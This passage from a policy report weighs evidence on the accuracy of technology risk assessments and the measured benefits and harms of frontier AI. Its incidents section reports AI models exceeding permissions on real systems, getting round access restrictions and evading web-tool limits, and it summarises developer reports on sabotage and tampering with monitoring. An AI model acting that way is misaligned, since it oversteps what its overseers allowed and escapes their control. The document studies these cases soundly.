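Assessors miss a harm when they discount a danger that turns out to be serious, and they raise a false alarm when a danger they feared turns out to be absent or minor. Suppose they study 100 technologies, 20 of which turn out to be harmful, and warn about 15 of the harmful ones and 10 of the safe ones. They have missed a quarter of the harms, and 40% of their 25 warnings were false alarms. A researcher would call them complacent after looking only at the five missed harms, or alarmist after looking only at the ten false alarms. Most studies of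 these errors start from a similarly partial list.

### Forecasts of technology and climate

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared early forecasts about the telephone with what happened. The best forecasters understood the technology and worked out who would pay for it. But some of them ran the telephone business, so they could help make their forecasts come true. Pool also chose a technology that succeeded, so his study left out any equally careful forecasts about inventions that failed.

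*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The average accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect, which the paper called "respectably high". This figure overstates the forecasters' skill because they chose what to forecast. If 70 of the 100 technologies on a list appeared, someone who had said yes to all of them would score 0.70. The average also leaves out anything important that nobody forecast, and it measures whether a technology arrived, not whether it did more good than harm.

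Climate scientists have a stronger record and a better way of scoring it. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with temperatures through 2017, and ten matched. But a projection combines a guess about future emissions with a model of how temperature responds to them, so a good model can give a wrong answer if people emit less than expected. The paper therefore also compared projected and observed warming for a given change in the planet's energy balance, and 14 of the 17 matched.

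These projections concern one slowly changing quantity. One of the four researchers worked at NASA, which had developed some of the models, but anyone can check the published data and code. A co-author argued on the climate science site RealClimate (2019) that the older models' success should increase confidence in current ones. That inference is reasonable because old and new models rely on the same physics. AI forecasters can extrapolate trends but have no comparable theory of why the trends should continue.

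### Forecasts of AI

Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

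| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
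| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early scores on new tests. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who expects two more points each year will predict 10% three years later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%.

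These results are weaker evidence of a general bias than the number of questions suggests. Todd graded himself, and several of the forecasts failed for the same reason, that AI systems improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one error than to five independent ones. Forecasters who overestimated AI progress in an earlier period would have made equally consistent errors in the other direction.

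Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and they were right. So people can underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating its effects on the economy. A judgement of net benefit depends on forecasts of those effects, and far fewer of these forecasts have reached their target dates.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found errors in the opposite direction when they checked their own scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. By February 2026, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. At that rate, a development they expected within 12 months would take about 18. They grouped related predictions before averaging them to get 65%, while averaging every prediction separately gave 75%. In July they raised their main estimate to about 75% as more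 data came in.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 of what it calls the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By August, five had come due and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and make radiologists obsolete by 2021. This does not contradict Todd. The loudest predictions tend to be bold, so many in a collection of them will be premature, while a panel of cautious forecasters will underestimate progress whenever it speeds up. Whether an assessor finds that people overestimate AI therefore depends on whose forecasts they collect.

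### Missed harms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is the best-known collection of missed harms. It traces hazards such as asbestos from the first warnings to the eventual action. The agency chose contributors who already knew their cases well, gave them seven questions to structure their chapters, and had the chapters peer-reviewed.

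Every case in the first volume was a missed harm. The collection can therefore show how officials come to ignore a warning, but not how often they do so or how many similar warnings they were right to ignore. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but found none of the replies suitable.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The second volume tried to fill this gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner drew on an analysis first published as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They found 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation. They accepted as genuine only the four in which regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence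 gave at least "high confidence", or 67%, that the risk was not real.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
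| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but the same table can also give much higher rates of false alarms. The rate is 12.5% among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner considered settled, as either real risks or false alarms. If all the cases with unsettled evidence eventually proved harmless, 36 of the 88, or 41%, would be false alarms. At least one of those unsettled cases, genetically modified organisms, has moved in that direction, as the later American review described in the previous section was reassuring about the safety of GM food.

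Their definition also makes a false alarm hard to prove. Scientists can rarely establish that something is harmless, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category of probable non-carcinogens. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the standard for calling a risk real was much lower. He argued that the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He wrote that under such criteria even a nonexistent risk could count as real.

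To count as a false alarm, a case must also have led regulators to act. The vaccine scare led some British parents to refuse vaccination for their children, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. This rule is sensible in a study of regulation, but someone assessing the effects of public warnings about AI would want to include such cases.

The larger problem is that all 88 cases were regulations that critics had called needless. The study measures how often those critics were right, and by its own criteria they were usually wrong. It does not measure how often regulators act needlessly, because that would require a list of everything they had restricted. So it cannot support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Nobody has counted false alarms and missed harms across the same set of technologies.

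A different sample gave a very different figure. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public warnings about health from 1948 to 1971, using decades of later evidence, and judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, which explains part of the difference. An earlier researcher had picked the cases from controversies in the news, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

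Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the valid warnings at the time. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right. Many warnings about frontier AI come from the companies that build it, whose researchers have the best access to the models and a commercial interest in how people see those models. The sources of warnings Mazur studied include no obvious equivalent.

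### What the false alarms cost

One of the four accepted false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of flu infected 12 American soldiers, one of whom died. It resembled the strain that killed tens of millions of people in 1918, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The flu never returned, but doctors had vaccinated about 40 million people by December, when officials suspended the programme because some of those people had developed a rare nerve disease. Six people with the disease had died.

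One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the choice open, but senior officials thought they could not distribute the vaccine fast enough once people fell ill. They had good reason to think so, because in the 1957 epidemic the flu had spread before most people were vaccinated. However, the committee never properly discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner thought mass vaccination was not clearly the wrong decision, given what scientists knew in 1976.

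As a precaution against southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, officials also had farmers plant more maize in 1971. In both cases the precaution was to do more of something. The other two false alarms led to restrictions on a product, so they are closer to the case of a government holding back an AI model. One led to an American rule that foods containing saccharin, a sweetener, must carry a cancer warning. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people.

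The other restriction was on food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. By then the World Health Organization had reviewed the evidence and found food irradiated at low doses safe to eat. Denmark's parliament restricted irradiation after that review, following one of the consensus conferences described earlier. The Danish case shows that a restriction can spread after the evidence that first justified it has weakened, although a citizens' panel may have good reasons to oppose a process that scientists consider safe for consumers.

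Hansen and Tickner argued that false alarms mostly cost money and can also encourage research and new products. The swine flu programme, for example, led to a national system for monitoring disease. But a government could have paid for that system without vaccinating 40 million people, so only benefits that depended on the false alarm should count in its favour.

### Costs of rules and benefits of treatments

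Assessors also have to estimate what it costs to act. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared agencies' estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American, with later studies of the same rules. An estimate counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the agency's own error range.

| What the agency estimated | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
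|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covered 28 rules. Estimates of total costs were too high for 14 of them and too low for three.

Companies often found cheaper ways to comply than officials had imagined. Before the American government limited residues of one toxic chemical in cattle, officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took other steps, and only three cows died. But total costs can also be lower than predicted because a rule achieves less than planned. If half the companies ignore a rule, the industry may spend half as much and prevent half as much harm. An analyst who corrected only the cost estimate would make the rule look much better than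 it was.

Harrington and colleagues could use only rules that somebody had later studied. Eight of the 25 relied on market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Such incentives are rare in practice and tend to produce cheaper reductions than expected. The cost figures mostly left out indirect effects, such as discouraged investment. Even the later figures were estimates, since nobody can observe what companies would have spent without the rule.

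Simpson (2011), an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, doubted in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that such results prove a bias, because an estimate can be right on average and still be too high most of the time. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $75 million and a 20% chance of costing $200 million. The expected cost is $100 million, and an agency that gives that figure will be too high four times out of five.

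Averaging the ratio of estimated to actual cost can also mislead. If the cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, an estimate of $100 million is right on average. But the ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so the average ratio is 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

Simpson found only 18 pairs of figures suitable for a better test. They showed no clear bias, but a test with so few pairs could easily have missed one. He concluded that the estimates might not be biased "so much as that they are bad". The White House budget office's 2005 review supports this. Of 40 rules with comparable figures, it found 16 estimates too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Nine of the rules it reviewed also appeared in the study by Harrington and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

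The direction of error also depends on who makes the estimate and what they want. In a study that Simpson summarised, 11 of 12 estimates of the cost of regulation, mostly made by the regulated industries, were more than double the later cost. Cost estimates for public works tend to be too low. In eight American cities, local officials greatly underestimated the cost of new railways and overestimated the number of passengers, according to research cited by Harrington and colleagues. Officials and contractors both gain when a railway goes ahead, so neither has much reason to question a low figure. An AI company is in a similar position when it estimates the benefits of its next model, and it has the same reason as the regulated industries to overestimate the cost of a proposed safety rule.

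Even unbiased estimates can mislead when people use them to choose between options. Suppose five policies are equally good and analysts make random errors in valuing each one. The policy with the highest estimate will probably be one they overvalued, so a government that picks it should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

Vinay Prasad, an American oncologist, and his colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, or 40%, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Doctors had adopted many of the contradicted practices because the reasoning behind them was plausible. The 40% figure does not apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice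 they already doubt and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. Still, the review shows that use by many professionals is weak evidence of benefit, and the same caution applies when a company cites the number of people who use its AI system.

### Applying the record to frontier AI

An assessor cannot apply any of these rates to AI. The share of false alarms was under 5% in one study and 42% in another, mainly because the researchers chose different cases and defined false alarms differently. Which figure an assessor used would determine whether they acted on almost every warning about AI or hesitated over many of them. Neither sample includes a technology with uses as varied as those of a general-purpose model.

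The speed of AI progress also makes assessment harder, because errors in a forecast of rapid growth build up quickly. Suppose an assessor expects the length of the tasks that AI can complete to double every seven months, but it doubles every five. The true length will be 1.6 times the forecast after one year and more than four times the forecast after three.

No past record shows how often assessors misjudge the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Ten years without a disaster would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%. Even this assumes that the risk stayed constant, which is implausible when the models keep changing. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record that assessors had missed it or that a warning had been right, so any list of past extinction warnings will contain only false alarms, however large the risk is.

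Assessors can still use the size of past errors to decide how wide a range to put around a new estimate. Harrington and colleagues could judge the total cost estimates for 19 rules, and only five counted as accurate. Regulators understand pollution controls much better than AI safeguards, so an assessor who put a range of 25% on either side of a cost estimate for a new AI rule would probably be overconfident. Widening the range is safer than applying a fixed discount. Simpson warned that it would be premature to lower all cost estimates, and the evidence on AI forecasts is too recent to justify raising every estimate of progress.

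Assessors can also make their judgements easier to check by recording the predictions behind them. The climate researchers could separate errors about emissions from errors about the climate because the original projections recorded assumptions about both. An AI assessment could include separate forecasts of what models will be able to do, how many people will use them, and what effects that use will have. If the forecast of job losses proved wrong, a later reviewer could tell whether the models were less capable than expected or employers were slow to adopt them.

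Policies can allow for error too. Legal Planet's *Misestimating regulatory costs* (2022) recommends letting companies choose how to comply, and notes that many rules provide relief if costs turn out much higher than expected. An AI rule could also include a provision that tightens it if harms exceed a stated level.

Finally, assessors can set a date for the next assessment when they publish the first. In the task-length example, an assessor who returned to the evidence every year would never be wrong by more than a factor of about 1.6, even if they kept assuming a seven-month doubling time. A fixed date also helps with restrictions. American regulators had reasonable grounds to withdraw permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, and scheduled reviews could have required them to show every few years that those grounds still held.

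## What can now be measured of frontier AI's benefits and harms

An assessor reviewing frontier AI at the end of 2026 would find far more evidence than a year earlier, but its quality would vary widely. Some comes from experiments in which researchers decide who uses AI, and some from observing people and companies that made their own choices about using it. Developers have also disclosed individual incidents, and forecasters have argued about effects that nobody has seen yet. Judging whether frontier AI is net beneficial requires evidence of similar quality for the benefits and the harms. So far, the evidence for the largest possible effects on both sides comes from forecasts.

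### Effects measured by experiment

Better weather forecasts are one of the clearest measured benefits. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a test of the company's AI model on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, intensity and wind structure were as good as the two-day forecasts of other leading models, which are a demanding baseline. TechSpot reported an outside researcher's preliminary comparison for the 2025 season, in which the five-day forecasts from Google's model missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, against 360 for the main American government model.

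However, WeatherNext is a specialised weather model, so the extra day of warning is not a benefit of frontier AI, and neither is the eye screening in India.

The evidence on general-purpose models is better for programming. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews trials at three companies, in which 4,867 programmers completed about 26% more tasks with AI, and novices gained the most. But when the research group METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on their own mature projects in 2025, it found that they took about 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

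Both results compare AI with no AI, but neither the 26% nor the 19% is a safe estimate for the agents of late 2026, because both come from older tools. METR ran a follow-up but called the result for newly recruited programmers "very weak evidence", according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. The problem was selection, meaning that the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. For example, if the programmers who gain most from AI avoid a trial that might make them work without it, the trial will understate the benefit.

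*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large experiments on a severe harm. It tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be relevant to making dangerous viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group had completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

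That result offers limited reassurance because only nine people finished, far fewer than expected. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with a success rate with AI anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, although that estimate could be consistent with no improvement.

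Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested often gave wrong answers on one difficult task, and newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Nobody can infer from this trial how much the models of late 2026 would help.

### Effects measured by observation

Programmers who finish more tasks with AI may also create more work for others. *Vibe Coding* cites records of 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but bugs per programmer, incidents per code change and review time grew several times faster than those gains. The programmers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes in their teams could explain part of the increase.

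Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a month, four of which caused a fault. With AI it makes 126 changes and 6% of them cause a fault, so faults rise from 4 to about 7.6. The team gains 26 changes and 3.6 faults. If a fault does more than about seven times as much harm as a change does good, the team is worse off, even though every programmer is more productive. A chatbot similarly improved the practice results of the Turkish students described earlier but left them worse prepared for a later test.

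Companies' own impressions are weaker evidence, because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, about two-thirds used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of those users, 31%, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains.

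The effect on young workers' jobs is the most disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They compared occupations more exposed to AI, where it could do or speed up many tasks, with less exposed ones. Banque de France's *Generative AI* made a similar comparison for France, and Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the French figures. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a study of Sweden's whole workforce.

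| Country and period | Age | Measure | Result in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2022 to June 2026 | 22–25 | Employment | 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations |
| France, since November 2022 | 21–29 | New permanent contracts | Down 28.3%, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed occupations |
| Sweden, to June 2025 | 22–25 | Employment | Down 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer |

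The American and French studies conflict less than they seem to. Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job losses, and no gap for experienced workers comparable to the one for young workers. In both countries, young people's difficulty is mainly in getting hired. In France, fewer contracts are also ending, which can hide a fall in hiring. If a firm normally has 20 young people join and 20 leave each year, and one year only 14 join and 15 leave, it employs just one fewer person, but six fewer young people get a first job there.

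The 19% gap compares changes in young people's employment in two groups of American occupations. Employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and rose by about 10% in the other, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. If each group began with 100 young workers and ten moved from the first to the second, the gap would be 18%, although nobody had lost work. In the payroll records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew. Treating the 19% gap as a count of lost jobs would therefore greatly overstate the harm.

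It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Responding to an earlier version of the American study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that attributing it to AI was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. But the gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

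Payroll data, unlike a trial, reflect whatever models employers are using at the time. On the same measure, the American gap was 15% in July 2025, so newer models had not eliminated it. But the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption was still modest.

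### Documented incidents

A well-documented incident proves that something can happen, but seldom shows how often. In July 2026, after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

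Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases in October, some of them on American government websites. The company's model, Claude, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

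Anthropic had little to gain from inventing these incidents, so readers can be fairly sure that they happened. Its judgement of their severity is harder to trust, because the company benefits if they seem mild and it did not name the organisations affected. However, it notified the government agencies, which could dispute its account.

These cases compare what the model did with what it had permission to do. That comparison can identify a failure, but a net judgement also requires a comparison with how people do the same work. If human contractors submitted the wrong form once in 10,000 tasks and an agent did so once in 50,000, replacing the contractors with the agent would reduce these errors as long as the number of tasks stayed the same. If the agent did 100 times as many tasks, it would make 20 times as many of these errors in total. The October account does not give the rates needed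 for this comparison, and a newer model could have a different rate.

News reports cannot fill the gap. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites OECD work showing that media coverage of AI incidents varies widely by subject and over time. Coverage can alert officials to a problem, but a doubling of reports may only mean that journalists are more interested. Better official records would help, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

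### Effects argued from theory or forecast

The same international report finds that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It treats catastrophic and existential risks differently because researchers poorly understand what conditions could trigger them.

Forecasts of capabilities are uncertain too. Xavier notes that the OECD attached no probabilities to its scenarios for 2030 and found too little evidence to rule any out. The French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. These are only expectations, though employers know more about their own hiring plans than most forecasters do.

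Forecasts are the only evidence about models that do not exist yet, so assessors can't ignore them. But forecasts often lack a baseline, such as an estimate of when researchers would cure a disease without AI.

### Why the benefits and harms do not line up

Many benefits have no market price. Google DeepMind has made its weather models free to download, for example, so their value can't be measured by sales. The company puts deaths from tropical cyclones at more than 700,000 over the past 50 years, or about 14,000 a year. If that average continued, better warnings that cut deaths by 1% would save about 140 lives a year. But the benefit can't be calculated from forecast accuracy alone, because it also depends on whether warnings reach people and whether those people can leave.

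Other benefits are private. Genre and Parpais reported that the French firms do not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, most of the gain from higher productivity will go to owners or employees rather than customers. The public could then learn little from a measured rise in output about who was better off, while a young person who missed out on a first job would already know about that loss.

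The worst harms are too rare for their frequency to be measured. None of Anthropic's 141,000 cybersecurity tests caused a global catastrophe, but statistically that record alone rules out only a chance above about 1 in 47,000 per test, at 95% confidence. If people gave agents a billion comparable tasks a year, a rate just below that limit would mean about 21,000 catastrophes. Nobody thinks the rate is anywhere near that high, but that belief rests on judgments about what the models can do rather than on the test count. Ziosi and colleagues note that estimates of loss of control also lack historical data.

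Test results also lag behind models. The biology trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. Newer models may be better at both useful and dangerous tasks, so old evidence does not consistently make frontier AI look better or worse than it is.

These gaps matter more than the remaining uncertainty about measured effects. Suppose assessors valued the measured effects of frontier AI at a net gain of $20 billion to $40 billion a year, while estimates of the expected annual loss from catastrophes ran from zero to $200 billion. The total could be anywhere from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $40 billion. Even perfect studies of programming and employment would not show whether the total was positive. Present evidence therefore cannot support a net judgement of frontier AI as a whole unless people agree on how to treat the unmeasured harms.

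### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is why the novices in the biology trial's control group had internet access. Suppose 66 out of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, and 92 would succeed with both the internet and a model. The model's marginal risk comes from the additional 26, and attributing all 92 to the model would exaggerate the harm of releasing it.

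The added risk measured for a new model depends heavily on which tools it is compared with. If each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% compared with the models already available, every developer can say that its own release adds little. But after ten such releases, the chance is 2.6 times as high. To measure this combined effect, a regulator could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022.

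The same reasoning applies to benefits. The 26% gain in the programming trials came from comparing AI with no AI, but a company deciding whether to release a new model should compare it with the previous one. If the old model raised output by 22% and the new one raises it by 26%, the new release adds only about 3%. The cyclone test met this standard because it used the best existing models as its baseline.

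People seldom test benefits this way, partly because they treat sales as proof. A customer who pays for a model presumably expects to gain from it. In most markets that is good enough, since the customer bears the loss if the product is useless. METR's study of experienced programmers shows that customers can be wrong, but a poor coding assistant mainly hurts the company that bought it.

That defence fails when a release also endangers people who did not buy the model. They bear a risk for the sake of the benefit, so they have good reason to ask how large the benefit is and whether a safer model could provide it. Holding benefits to a stricter standard could sometimes strengthen the case for a release. For instance, a direct comparison might show that a new model finds serious software flaws that the old one missed.

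### How developers judge their own models

Developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards or is too dangerous to release. Ziosi and colleagues found that these rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and that companies use the thresholds differently. Under Meta's 2025 framework, crossing a threshold can lead to "do not release" or "stop development". Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks from the same year, it triggers stricter safety and security measures. Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting.

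A threshold replaces the weighing of benefits and harms with a limit on dangerous capabilities. A model that writes slightly better advertisements passes as easily as one that would speed up cancer research if both fall below the limit, and even a very large benefit would not justify releasing a model above it. This stops a company from excusing a dangerous capability by making generous claims about benefits. But whoever sets the threshold has already judged how much risk the benefits are worth, usually without saying so.

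Developers also tend to judge each risk separately and leave out a safety margin. Suppose a company accepts up to a 1% chance of serious harm from each of five independent risks. A model just under the limit on all five would pass every test but still have almost a 5% chance of causing at least one of the harms. Established industries have ways to judge risks together. One rule allows an increase in one risk if there is an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Applying that rule to AI would require a common measure for harms as different as cyberattacks and discrimination.

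Developers' risk reports give more detail on particular dangers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR, an outside organization, reviewed the report. The conclusion did not cover people misusing the models or losing their jobs to them, so even if it is correct, it does not show that the models were net beneficial.

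Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the risk that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, might use extensive access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Three days after publication, the company clarified that its staff had tested the defences of one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Publishing the correction was good practice, but it also shows how much readers depend on the company's description of its own tests, especially since Anthropic withheld parts of the text from the public.

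The company that writes such a report chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish, and it earns money if the model goes on sale. A serious accident would damage its business, which gives it a reason to be careful, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people with no share in the revenue. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, by contrast, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

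### Claims that the evidence supports

A specialised AI model has improved tropical cyclone forecasts by about a day compared with other leading models. This improvement is well supported, but the number of lives saved is unknown. In company trials, programmers, particularly novices, have completed more tasks with general-purpose AI. The evidence does not yet show whether that gain outweighs the extra faults and reviews for a whole team. A company could find out by comparing teams instead of individuals.

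Mid-2025 models did not dramatically help novices do complex biology. This casts doubt on claims that those models made such work easy for anyone, but it does not justify releasing a 2027 model without testing it. Anthropic's disclosures establish that advanced models sometimes exceed their permissions on real systems, so an organisation that gives an agent access to sensitive forms or servers should limit what the agent can do, even if the chance of a failure is unknown.

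Young people entering AI-exposed occupations in the United States, France and Sweden have done worse than their peers in less exposed ones, while experienced workers mostly have not. It is still unclear how much of the difference AI caused. That matters a good deal when deciding whether to tax or restrict AI, but less when deciding whether to help young people find a first job, because they would need that help whether AI or a weak economy had reduced entry-level hiring.

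## What makes a public assessment trusted and used

A correct assessment of frontier AI would change little if everyone who disliked its conclusion could easily dismiss it. Critics can dismiss an AI company's report on a model it wants to sell, and the company can dismiss a report by a campaign group that wants to stop it. A government that wants an assessment both sides might accept therefore has to consider who conducts it as well as the method they use.

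In 2003 David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard described three qualities that scientific advice needs to influence decisions. Advice is salient if it answers a question that decision makers face, in time for them to use the answer. It is credible if they believe the evidence and reasoning are sound. It is legitimate if people think the process treated their values and interests fairly. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) applies these qualities to OTA and cites the Harvard group's finding that most efforts to improve one quality weakened the others.

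Suppose a committee will vote in three weeks on whether developers must test AI agents before releasing them. An assessor who answers in two weeks has no time for outside reviewers to find mistakes. If the assessor invites developers, unions and campaigners to comment on a draft, more of them may accept the result, but it will arrive after the vote. Borrowing engineers from an AI company would make a fast answer more accurate but give the company's opponents a reason to distrust it.

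### How OTA gained trust and lost its funding

OTA began too close to the politicians it served. Members of its board had their own aides working in the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Congress had cut the budget. The aides probably made OTA more useful to the members who placed them there, but they gave everyone else reason to doubt its fairness.

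The board then stopped taking part in hiring and choosing advisory panels. From 1979 a new director, John Gibbons, worked hard to keep the office away from disputes between the parties. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and OTA refused. Goldman regards the episode as the test of OTA's new independence.

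The refusal did not persuade the plan's supporters. According to the Congressional Research Service, Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they praised it and advised against withdrawing it. But experts from the missile-defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned its technical accuracy, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage thought OTA's quality controls were generally as careful as those of other congressional agencies, but it worried most about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player", while Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being obsessed with discrediting the missile shield.

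Gibbons could have let the Pentagon nominate one of the reviewers. If that person had also found the paper sound, critics would have had less to complain about. If not, OTA could have published the disagreement. Either way, the process would have taken a few weeks and made the refusal easier to defend.

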